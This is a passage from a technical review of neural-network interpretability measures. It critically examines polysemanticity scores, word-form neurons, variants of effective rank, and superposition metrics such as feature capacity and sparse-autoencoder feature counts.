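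The main finding is that PSI rose with depth in ResNet-50. The median score in the last block of layers was higher than the scores of three quarters of the neurons in the block before it. The paper infers that polysemanticity emerges as networks form abstract representations. However, high-scoring neurons in the earlier block responded to textures and patterns that occur in many classes, such as fur or latticework, while those in the last block responded to parts such as dog faces and car wheels. Q and D are higher for clusters that match classes and have obvious names, so PSI could rise with depth even if the neurons were no more mixed. The comparison also covers only two blocks of one network.

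The paper also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch that activated each neuron most in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch from another of the neuron's clusters lowered it. The paper presents this as evidence that the clusters are real. The drop is puzzling, though, because both replacement patches were among the neuron's 50 strongest, and a neuron that responds to two things should stay active when one replaces the other.

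The rankings are also unstable. The correlation of 0.42 between the rankings from 40 and from 50 patches is the more worrying of the two given earlier, because the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50. Some of the disagreement may come from the calibration, since a standard deviation estimated from 20 random samples is imprecise. Changing the network that embeds the text prompts also altered the results. Across 200 neurons, the D scores from two such networks had a correlation of only about 0.21. PSI may still help a researcher find candidates for inspection, but a neuron's position in the ranking means little by itself.

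### Several descriptions per neuron in language models

Language models take passages of text as input, and most methods for describing their neurons produce one description per neuron. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) produces five. It samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, embeds them with a sentence encoder and groups them into five clusters. For each cluster, a language model then describes what the 20 passages that activate the neuron most have in common.

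To score the neuron, the program embeds the five descriptions and takes their average cosine similarity. A low score means the descriptions differ, so despite the name "polysemanticity score", lower values indicate more polysemanticity. The score handles faceted neurons well. One unit in a sparse autoencoder had five clusters whose descriptions all referred to time in different contexts, and it scored as monosemantic. By contrast, a neuron in GPT-2 XL that an earlier list had marked as possibly monosemantic received descriptions as different as quantities and indefinite articles.

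Unlike PSI, PRISM showed no consistent trend with depth across the four language models that Kopf and colleagues examined. The networks, data and measures all differ, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they give no reason to think that polysemanticity generally rises with depth.

Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions by asking a language model to write ten texts for each one. They then calculated the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a random text does (the AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless description). For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the results depended on the number of clusters:

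| Clusters | AUC of the best description | Mean AUC of all descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With more clusters, the best description scored higher but the average score fell. Part of the improvement comes from choosing the best of several attempts. With ten independent test texts per description, the best of five unrelated descriptions would reach about 0.61 by chance. The observed best score of 0.85 is well above that, so some clusters capture what activates the neuron. The falling average suggests that others are fragments of the same pattern or describe little.

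Descriptions can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The sparse autoencoder units of Gemma, a Google language model, had the most similar descriptions and so counted as the most monosemantic, but the mean AUC of those descriptions was 0.43, below the level of a useless description. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the formula counts ties as failures, which lowers the scores of units that are often at zero. A person who relied on five consistent but inaccurate descriptions would predict a unit's activity badly, so the unit would not be legible in the sense used here.

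### What the embedding model and the number of clusters decide

All three methods replace a fixed list of classes with groups that emerge from the neuron's own inputs. They can therefore detect a theme that no label covers, without a person inspecting each neuron. But they depend on another network's measure of similarity. In *PURE*, the study that found the neuron for lipstick and wild boars, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used an earlier score based on the distances between two clusters of CLIP embeddings. They acknowledge that the score assumes these embeddings are a good indicator of what people find interpretable. The SemanticLens scores have some direct support, since they correlated with people's ratings in a user study.

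However, concepts with similar meanings are not always the same feature. In the SemanticLens work, Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a striped boarfish's are similar in meaning but may be different features to a network that has to tell the animals apart. A single feature can also appear in images of very different things. *PURE* describes a neuron that responded to white spots, both on dark circular objects and on birds' wings. An embedding model that gives more weight to the object than to the spots would separate these images into two groups, making the neuron look polysemantic.

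The number of clusters is a second assumption. SemanticLens always splits the inputs in two and PRISM in five, while PSI chooses between two and five. None of them allows a single cluster, so each needs a later check of whether the split was meaningful. Even when a neuron has one theme, its inputs vary, and the clustering algorithm searches for the split that separates them most. If the inputs follow a bell curve along a line, with no gap, splitting them in two still puts the centres about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The index DPMI uses a Dirichlet-process model, which avoids fixing the number of clusters beforehand.

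### Neurons that respond to a word and not its meaning

Grouping by meaning is likely to mislead for neurons like the one mentioned earlier that fires for both senses of "bank". The passages that activate it most strongly would be about lending and about rivers, and a sentence encoder would probably put these in different clusters. PRISM's descriptions are less likely to name the word itself because the language model is instructed not to list the highlighted words and to look for overarching concepts.

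*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how much such neurons matter, using pairs of sentences that cross two factors:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection in which people had labelled the senses. For each pair of word uses, it compared the activations of a layer's neurons at the target word. In nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in two senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did, so similarity depended more on spelling than on meaning.

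The study's measure of this is a ratio. The numerator is the similarity for the same word in different senses minus the similarity for synonyms. The denominator is the similarity when word and sense both match minus the similarity when neither does. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Word form explains a larger share of the overlap than this ratio. If word form adds L to the similarity and meaning adds M, the ratio is (L − M)/(L + M), and the share due to word form is (1 + ratio)/2, or about 87% in the first layer and 65% in the last.

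Some of this is unsurprising, because a language model receives the same input vector for "bank" in both senses. The ratio calculated from those input vectors alone was 0.71 for GPT-2, nearly as high as in the first layer. The study emphasizes that the first layer exceeds this baseline in GPT-2 and similar models, but the difference is small, and in two models that read text in both directions the first layer was below it. In the later layers, the influence of meaning grows with depth but does not exceed that of word form.

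Without using the sense labels, the study identified neurons that fired consistently for a given word and much less for others. It then compared each neuron's activations on the word's two senses. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word-form neurons did not distinguish the senses, meaning their average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. The averages differed by more than two standard deviations in only 0.1% of the neurons.

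With about ten sentences per sense, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on sense would exceed the lower cutoff more than a quarter of the time by chance. So 67.3% is roughly what we would expect if nearly all the word-form neurons were like this. But the selection partly favours this result, because a neuron whose activation changes with the sense is less consistent across sentences and so less likely to be selected.

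The study also tested what the neurons do by replacing their activations with their average values, a form of ablation. It measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group, the changes were:

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
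| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Blind to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing sense-selective neurons mainly harmed predictions for their own sense, while replacing sense-blind neurons had little effect on predictions for either sense. The effect for sense B is large, but the effect for sense A is smaller than the change from replacing random neurons, so it may be noise. In a second, more convincing test, GPT-2 assigned higher probability to words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. This fell by 8 percentage points without the sense-selective neurons and by less than 1 without the sense-blind ones.

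Responding equally to both senses of a word does not prove that a unit represents the word's form. The study describes a sparse autoencoder unit that responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and concludes that it encodes lexical form. But the unit fired on 47.5% of all inputs. A unit active that often would respond about equally to both senses of many words even if it were unrelated to them.

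More than half of the input pairs behind the flagged neurons shared a word, but adjusting the polysemanticity score for word-form neurons reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. The adjustment covers just the 50 strongest word-form neurons for each word, so the study treats these figures as a lower bound.

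## Computing the effective rank of a layer

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. The running example has rank 2, because the row for A points in one direction and the rows for B and C share another. Rank is of little use for real activations, because it counts a direction in full however slightly the activations extend along it. If every entry in the example had a random error of about 0.001, the rows for B and C would no longer be identical and the rank would rise to 3, the maximum for three rows, while the effective rank would change by less than 0.01. Because rank counts such small variations in full, a real layer examined on many inputs usually has a rank close to its number of live neurons.

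### Singular values

The calculation starts from the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly the activations extend in different directions. The first direction is the one along which the activations are largest overall. Its singular value σ₁ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared coordinates along that direction. Each later direction is the strongest one at right angles to all the earlier ones. Equivalently, multiplying by any matrix amounts to a rotation, a rescaling of each axis by its own singular value, and another rotation (Balduzzi, 2026, *Differential Functionalism*). The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, which cannot exceed the smaller of N and n.

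In the running example, the strongest direction is an equal mixture of neurons 1 and 4. Input A lies √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 units along it, and B and C have no component along it, so σ₁ = 2.83. The second direction is the axis of neuron 2. B and C each lie one unit along it, so σ₂ = √2 = 1.41. The other singular values are zero. Neither the dead neuron nor the duplicate adds a direction, but the duplicate increases σ₁.

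### Roy and Vetterli's definition

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a substitute for rank that could vary continuously, so that numerical optimisation could minimise it in signal-processing problems. They turn the singular values into shares of their sum and take the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_Q), where Q is the smaller of N and n

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

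Effective rank is computed the same way as the effective number of classes, with singular values in place of class averages. In the running example, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is 0.637 and the effective rank is 1.89.

The effective rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only if exactly one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. It falls as the spectrum (the list of singular values) becomes more uneven. Roy and Vetterli illustrate this with a four-by-four matrix of correlations controlled by one parameter, ρ. The ordinary rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but by their formula the effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0, about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

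A theorem that Campbell published in 1960 justifies calling the effective rank a number of dimensions. The theorem concerns R independent random vectors with M coordinates each, whose variances along the different directions are the singular values. All the products of one coordinate from each vector form an array with M^R entries, but for large R, roughly (effective rank)^R coefficients are enough to reproduce the array with negligible error. The effective rank is therefore the average number of coefficients needed per vector.

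For a layer of neurons, this argument supports a slightly different formula, which uses shares of the squared singular values. If the columns have a mean of zero, the variance of the activations along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, so Campbell's theorem applied to the activations leads to this formula. The difference can be noticeable even in two dimensions. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the effective rank is 1.28 when calculated from the singular values of their activations and 1.03 when calculated from those of their covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the first set.

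### Related formulas

The participation ratio also uses squared singular values, but it replaces the entropy with a sum of squares. If q_k = σ_k² / Σσ_j² is a direction's share of the variance, then

participation ratio = 1 / Σ q_k²

The reciprocal 1/Σ q_k² is never larger than the exponential of the entropy of the shares q_k. The sum Σ q_k² is the arithmetic mean of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves, and exp(−entropy) is their geometric mean with the same weights. A geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so exp(−entropy) ≤ Σ q_k², and taking reciprocals gives exp(entropy) ≥ 1/Σ q_k².

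The stable rank, 1 / q₁, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) uses it to judge how far a weight matrix can be compressed. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, because a weighted average of the shares cannot exceed the largest share.

Another measure, srank, is the smallest k for which the k largest singular values make up at least 1 − δ of the sum of all the singular values, usually with δ = 0.01.

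The table compares the measures on two matrices, the running example and an invented layer of 1,000 neurons. The invented layer has ten strong directions, each with a singular value of 100, and 990 weak ones, each with a singular value of 1. Together, the weak directions account for about 1% of the sum of the squared singular values, as low-level noise might.

| Measure | Running example | Ten strong directions plus noise |
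|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 2 | 1,000 |
| srank, δ = 0.01 | 2 | 981 |
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | 1.89 | 197 |
| Entropy of squared singular values | 1.65 | 11.1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 10.2 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 10.1 |

The measures nearly agree on the small example but differ by a factor of almost a hundred on the large one. If the values are not squared, many weak directions can outweigh a few strong ones. This weighting is a fault if the weak directions are noise, but if they contain rare features that the network uses, the participation ratio hides them.

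### One name for several formulas

Papers call several of these quantities "effective rank". *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the name for srank. It measures the srank of the features of Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each possible action, and associates a falling srank with poor performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) uses the same formula and threshold for the last hidden layer. Balduzzi gives the name to the participation ratio and calculates it from a Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each output is to each input.

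Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, define effective rank as a fraction of the network's size, calculated from the strengths of the components that make up their model's connection matrix. For the wiring of a fruit fly's central brain, they report a participation ratio of 0.18 times the number of neurons. Their formula converts this to an effective rank of about 0.28, so closely related definitions can give values that differ by a factor of about one and a half.

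Zerihun (2025), in *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization*, quotes Roy and Vetterli's definition but measures how much rank a network needs for its task, whereas the formulas above measure how much rank a given matrix uses. The study replaced the weight matrices of an image classifier with products of two thinner matrices, which caps their rank, and trained the resulting network to imitate the original at sixteen different caps. It defines the effective rank as the range of caps that gave 85% to 95% of the original's accuracy, about 16 to 34 in this case. The estimate comes from one model and one random seed.

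An effective rank is hard to interpret on its own, and a change in it has no fixed meaning even when everyone uses the same formula. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* that their method raised the effective rank of a molecular representation from 65.32 to 88.42. They take the lower value as a sign of collapse and the higher one as a sign of a richer representation. Researchers studying grokking, by contrast, tend to welcome a falling rank as a sign of a simpler solution.

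### Subtracting the mean

Many researchers first centre the activation matrix by subtracting each neuron's mean from its column. In the running example, this changes the row for A to (4/3, −2/3, 0, 4/3) and the rows for B and C to (−2/3, 1/3, 0, −2/3). All three rows now lie on one line through the origin, so the effective rank is exactly 1 by every formula in the table.

Both values describe the layer correctly. The uncentred value of 1.89 means that the layer produces two patterns of activity at right angles, one stronger than the other. The centred value of 1 means that the inputs differ only in whether they belong to class A. The centred value is more relevant to what the layer distinguishes, because a pattern that is the same for all inputs cannot help identify which input is present.

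Centring can also raise the effective rank, by a large amount in ReLU layers. ReLU outputs are never negative, so without centring the mean activation adds a strong direction. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons receive independent inputs from a standard normal distribution. With plenty of data, the centred participation ratio is 100, because the neurons are independent and have equal variance. Without centring it is about 9, because the mean direction accounts for about a third of the sum of squares. Roy and Vetterli's formula is much less sensitive to the mean and gives about 93 without centring.

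Papers also differ in whether they centre the activations and square the singular values. Leon centres the activations and uses unsquared singular values, while the two reinforcement-learning papers apply the srank formula to the raw features. Xu calculates an entropy from the uncentred hidden states of language models, averaged over each prompt. This entropy uses squared singular values and base-2 logarithms, so the corresponding number of dimensions is 2 raised to the entropy.

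### The number of inputs

The rank of an activation matrix cannot exceed the number of inputs, so a small sample limits every measure in this family. The effect continues well beyond the point where there are as many inputs as neurons. For independent, normally distributed activations with a mean of zero and equal variance, the participation ratio is close to Nn/(N + n + 1). A layer of 1,000 such neurons has a true dimension of 1,000, but the measured value depends on the sample:

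| Inputs | Participation ratio | Divided by the maximum possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 0.99 |

For a square matrix, the value of one half matches the one Clark and colleagues give for a random connection matrix. Random fluctuations make some singular values larger than others even when no direction is special. Roy and Vetterli's formula is again less sensitive and gives an effective rank of about 805 for 1,000 inputs. Real layers often have far fewer strong directions than neurons, in which case fewer inputs are enough, but nobody knows this in advance. A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with more inputs until the result stops rising.

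Dividing by the maximum possible rank, the smaller of N and n, does not make samples of different sizes comparable. In the last column, the normalised value falls and then rises again, although the layer is the same throughout.

Leon divides the effective rank by this maximum, which complicates the comparison between the two tasks because their maximums differ. The network had 1,000 neurons in both. Counting training and test examples together, the task based on the product of three numbers had 1,100 inputs and the task with four clusters had 400, so the maximums were 1,000 and 400. With every mechanism except threshold modulation switched on, the normalised effective ranks were 0.010 and 0.191, a ratio of about 19. Multiplying by the maximums gives about 10 and 76 dimensions, a ratio of less than 8. The figure for the cluster task might well rise with more data, since each input has its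 own random noise in 40,000 coordinates.

Dead neurons also lower the normalised value when there are more inputs than neurons, because they increase the maximum without adding to the effective rank. In the first task, 58.5% of the neurons were dead, so dividing by the number of live neurons would give 0.024 instead of 0.010.

### A few very large activations

In some language models, a few coordinates of the hidden state reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, sometimes only at particular positions, such as the start of a text. Squaring these values makes them dominate the spectrum.

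Suppose that 100 uncorrelated neurons have a typical activation of size 1 on 1,000 inputs, so the participation ratio is 100. If one of the 100,000 activations changes to 1,000, the participation ratio falls to about 1.2, while Roy and Vetterli's effective rank falls to about 57. The other 99 neurons still carry the same information, so it would be wrong to take the value of 1.2 as evidence of a compressed representation.

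Centring removes most of a coordinate's effect on the effective rank if the coordinate is large and nearly constant across inputs, but it does not help if the coordinate is large on only a few. In that case, a researcher can report the effective rank with and without the affected coordinates or positions. If the two values differ greatly, the one computed from the full spectrum mainly reflects the outliers.

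### Changing the scale of one neuron

The effective rank of a layer can change even when the network computes the same function. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A researcher can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten, which makes its activations ten times larger, and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The two changes cancel, so the network's outputs stay the same.

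Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or rotating it does not change its effective rank. They also note that the only elementary row or column operation that preserves effective rank is swapping two rows or two columns, so multiplying a single column by ten can change it.

Take two neurons that fire on different inputs, each with an activation of 1. Without centring, both singular values are 1 and every measure gives 2. After the first neuron's activations grow tenfold, the singular values are 10 and 1:

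| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | 2 | 1.36 |
| Entropy of squared singular values | 2 | 1.06 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.02 |
| srank, δ = 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Class count at half of each neuron's maximum | 1 | 1 |

The srank stays the same at a factor of ten, but a factor of 100 would reduce it to 1. The class count stays the same at any factor because its threshold grows with the activations, and purity does not change either. A class count that used one fixed threshold for the whole layer could change.

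Training with weight decay, a common form of regularisation, tends to remove arbitrary differences in scale between neurons. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which for a given function is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. Comparisons between networks trained in the same way are therefore more reasonable. But two networks trained with different amounts of weight decay could differ in effective rank partly because their neurons have different scales.

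Centring each neuron's activations and dividing them by their standard deviation removes the problem, because the calculation then uses the correlations between neurons instead of their covariances. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on effective dimensionality, allows for either and describes the result as an equivalent number of independent dimensions with equal variance. However, a neuron with tiny, irrelevant fluctuations then counts as much as one that strongly affects the output, and a dead neuron can't be rescaled because its standard deviation is zero. Multiplying each neuron's activations by the length of its outgoing weight vector also cancels the factor of ten, and it gives little weight to neurons that barely affect the next layer.

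### Activations and weights

Some studies calculate the effective rank of a layer's weight matrix W instead of its activations. This needs no inputs, but it reflects only which directions the layer could pass on. The activations also depend on which directions the inputs contain and on what the activation function does to them.

A layer's weight matrix can have a much higher or much lower rank than its activations. If every input is a multiple of the same vector, even a full-rank weight matrix produces outputs along a single direction before the bias and activation function are applied. Conversely, suppose a layer receives one number x and has three neurons that output ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). Its weight matrix has one column and so has rank 1. For x = 1, 2 and 3, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which span three dimensions because each ReLU bends at a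 different value of x.

Clark and colleagues treat the effective rank of the weights and the dimension of the activity as separate quantities in their theory of recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another. They found that the dimension of the activity depended on the connection matrix only through the matrix's effective rank and the variance of its entries.

Measures of a layer's weights can be useful for predicting the effects of compression. Xu tested whether the spectra of weight matrices predict how much accuracy language models lose when low-rank approximations replace those matrices. For one compression method, Xu multiplied the fraction of parameters kept by the average stable rank. With each data point held out in turn, this formula predicted the loss with a correlation of 0.89 in attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text. That correlation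 is probably too high, because Xu compared at least 42 formulas on 16 data points for that method and layer type. For the simplest compression method, the best formula for overall accuracy had a correlation of only 0.28.

The scale problem also applies to weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights (one row of W) by ten generally changes the singular values of W, even if a compensating change in the next layer keeps the network's function the same.

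## What effective rank says about superposition

Effective rank ignores the neuron basis. If R is a rotation, the rotated activation matrix is HR, and

(HR)(HR)ᵀ = HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ

The nonzero singular values of the activation matrix H are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of HHᵀ, so rotating the activations does not change them. Rotation also does not change the participation ratio or any other measure that uses only the singular values.

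Rotating the activations can change how many classes each neuron responds to, but it doesn't change the effective rank. Suppose two neurons output (1, 0) for inputs of class A and (0, 1) for inputs of class B. Each neuron responds to one class, and the effective rank without centring is 2. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for A and (−0.71, 0.71) for B. If we count absolute activations, as Haider and colleagues do, each neuron now responds to two classes and its purity falls from 1 to 0.5, while the effective rank is still 2. With four neurons and four classes, a suitable rotation gives every neuron an activation of size 0.5 on every class, which raises the class count from 1 to 4 and leaves the effective rank at 4.

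This applies only to rotating the activations. If the network rotated the inputs to a ReLU instead, the ReLU would set the −0.71 to 0 and the effective rank would fall to 1.80.

Effective rank does not depend on the neuron basis. This is no disadvantage for studying superposition, because superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, and a rotation preserves angles. Effective rank is limited, however, because it counts dimensions rather than features.

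### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a model small enough to plot every feature direction. The input x is a list of artificial features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

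Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

When a model has two dimensions for five features, how many it represents depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are nearly always present, the model represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If the features are equally important and each is present on only 5% of inputs, the model represents all five, with their directions spaced evenly like the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

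The pentagon's geometry shows why the ReLU matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If each direction has a length of 1.20, each bias is −0.45, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then the readout for feature 1 is 1. The bias cancels the interference at its two neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative values at the other two. But a feature at strength 0.5 is read out as 0.28, so the recovery is not perfect.

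Recovery can fail completely when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their readouts are both zero, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, has a readout of 0.45. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so the model can tolerate such errors.

If the features fire independently and equally often, the covariance matrix of h is proportional to the sum of the products wᵢwᵢᵀ. If the vectors wᵢ form a pentagon, this sum is the same in every direction of the plane, so the two singular values are equal and the effective rank is 2. Two equally frequent features at right angles also give an effective rank of 2 after centring.

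Elhage and colleagues distinguish these cases with a quantity they call the dimensionality of a feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to a length of 1. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including i itself, project onto feature i's direction. For a pentagon of unit vectors, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 0.4. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1.

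The same calculation works for other arrangements in a plane:

| Arrangement | Features | Effective rank | Dimensionality of each feature | Total dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Two opposite pairs at right angles | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A hundred evenly spaced directions | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |

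The total dimensionality is also 2 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the arrangements any better than effective rank does. Only the dimensionality per feature distinguishes them, and calculating it requires knowing the feature directions.

Effective rank also depends on how often features occur. If one feature in the pentagon has ten times the variance of each of the others, the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.42. For two features at right angles with the same imbalance, it is 1.20, so the layer with superposition has the higher effective dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that making one feature more frequent pushes the others away from it, so in a trained model the directions would also move.

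When features are rare, a scatter plot of the pentagon's activations would show most points on five rays from the origin, while a plot for two features at right angles would show most points on two. A covariance matrix contains only averages of products of two coordinates, and these averages can be the same for both plots. Detecting the extra features therefore requires more information than the singular values contain.

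### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity the capacity of a feature and write it as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Dividing the numerator and denominator by ‖wᵢ‖² gives Elhage and colleagues' formula. Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities sum to at most the number of dimensions. Rotating all the directions together, or rescaling them by the same factor, leaves the capacities unchanged.

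If the features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity can also be interpreted as the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout. In the pentagon, reading along a feature's own direction without a ReLU therefore explains 40% of that feature's variance. Total capacity in two dimensions is at most two, so these readouts together explain at most two features' worth of variance, and recovering all five features well requires a non-linear decoder.

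Shi and colleagues give a simpler example of this dependence. When two sparse features share one dimension, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a ReLU decoder can explain nearly all of that variance if the features are rare enough. So the number of features a layer represents depends on which decoders we allow, and the singular values don't determine that choice.

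Scherlis and colleagues use capacity to explain when features share dimensions. The model allocates capacity so that a small increase would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares. A feature gets a whole dimension if it is important enough and none if it is unimportant enough. In their toy model, which squares its activations, six equally important features in three dimensions get a capacity of 0.5 each if they are sparse.

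In this model, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, extreme values, is above 3. Otherwise, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Features that take uniformly distributed positive or negative values when present can therefore share dimensions only if each is present on fewer than 60% of inputs. Proofs about models like Elhage and colleagues' also support the link between sparsity and superposition. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, derive upper and lower bounds on the loss that become tight when features are very sparse.

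Even knowing the number of features and the capacity of each is not enough to determine how readable the neurons are. In a layer of two neurons, four features could form two opposite pairs, one along each axis, so that each neuron responds to two features. The four features could instead point at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Every capacity is 0.5 and the effective rank is 2 in both arrangements, but in the second, each neuron responds to at least three features however we rotate the layer. Scherlis and colleagues make the general point that features arranged in many small, mutually perpendicular groups allow a choice of neurons that each mix only a few features, whereas one large group does not.

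### Dividing a known number of features by effective rank

If a researcher already knows the features, effective rank can serve as the denominator of a superposition measure. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, put the features' directions in the rows of a matrix and define

superposition index = number of features / effective rank of the directions

The index is 2.5 for the pentagon and 1 for two features at right angles. The researchers estimated the directions from class averages and from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a given concept in the activations, so the index covers only concepts they thought to test.

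Effective rank also does not show how the directions are arranged in the space. Pertl and colleagues contrast six directions in a near-regular hexagon with six in two opposite clusters, and give both an effective rank of about 2. The second value is wrong for tight clusters, because opposite directions lie on the same line and have an effective rank close to 1. Without centring, two tight clusters at right angles would illustrate the point correctly, because their effective rank is also about 2 but no decoder could separate the features within a cluster.

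To detect such differences, they add a measure that compares the average squared cosine between pairs of directions with its value for random directions and with its lowest possible value. But for directions of equal length, this average depends only on the singular values, so it is another summary of the same spectrum. It is 0.4 for both the hexagon and the two clusters at right angles, which is the minimum for six directions in a plane. Squaring the cosine also makes opposite directions count as identical, although a ReLU decoder can separate opposite features that occur one at a time.

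The index was still useful in their experiments. They trained networks to detect combinations of cycles, such as a triangle and a hexagon, in graphs (data made of nodes and links). The 16 dimensions left room for each of the four cycle lengths to have its own direction. Yet in one design, 87.8% of the trained networks had at least one pair of cycle features with a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value. The share was 78.8% when the network combined information from the nodes by taking the maximum instead of the mean.

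*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) defines a "jamming index" as the average number of features active on the same input divided by a participation ratio. The index is closer to a measure of interference than to a count of stored features, because features interfere only when they are active together. If one feature is active at a time and the participation ratio is calculated from the activations, five features arranged in a pentagon and two perpendicular features would both score 0.5.

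### Estimating the number of features with a sparse autoencoder

In a trained network, nobody has a complete list of the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate their number from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z and then reconstructs them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activity of the SAE's units, so that few are active on any input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

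The method then calculates each unit's share of the activity over all the inputs. If Aᵢ is the sum of unit i's absolute activations, then

pᵢ = Aᵢ / Σⱼ Aⱼ

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

superposition = F / number of neurons

F, the effective number of features, uses the same formula as effective rank, with SAE units in place of singular values. This makes a large difference because an SAE can have more units than the layer has neurons, while the number of singular values cannot exceed the number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues first tried the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix of the SAE's units, but the number of neurons also limited that matrix's rank.

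If an SAE gives each of the pentagon's features its own unit and all five are equally active, F is 5 and the superposition measure is 2.5. For two perpendicular features, the measure is 1. So it distinguishes the two cases, which effective rank cannot do.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, and they cite Shannon's source coding theorem in support. That theorem concerns the average number of bits needed to name items drawn from a distribution, whereas the number of perpendicular directions the features need depends on how many features there are, however rarely each occurs. If one of the pentagon's features accounts for a hundred times as much SAE activity as each of the others, F falls to 1.24 and the superposition measure to 0.62, which would indicate no superposition. But the five features still share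 two dimensions, so a value below 1 doesn't rule out superposition.

#### Validation in toy models

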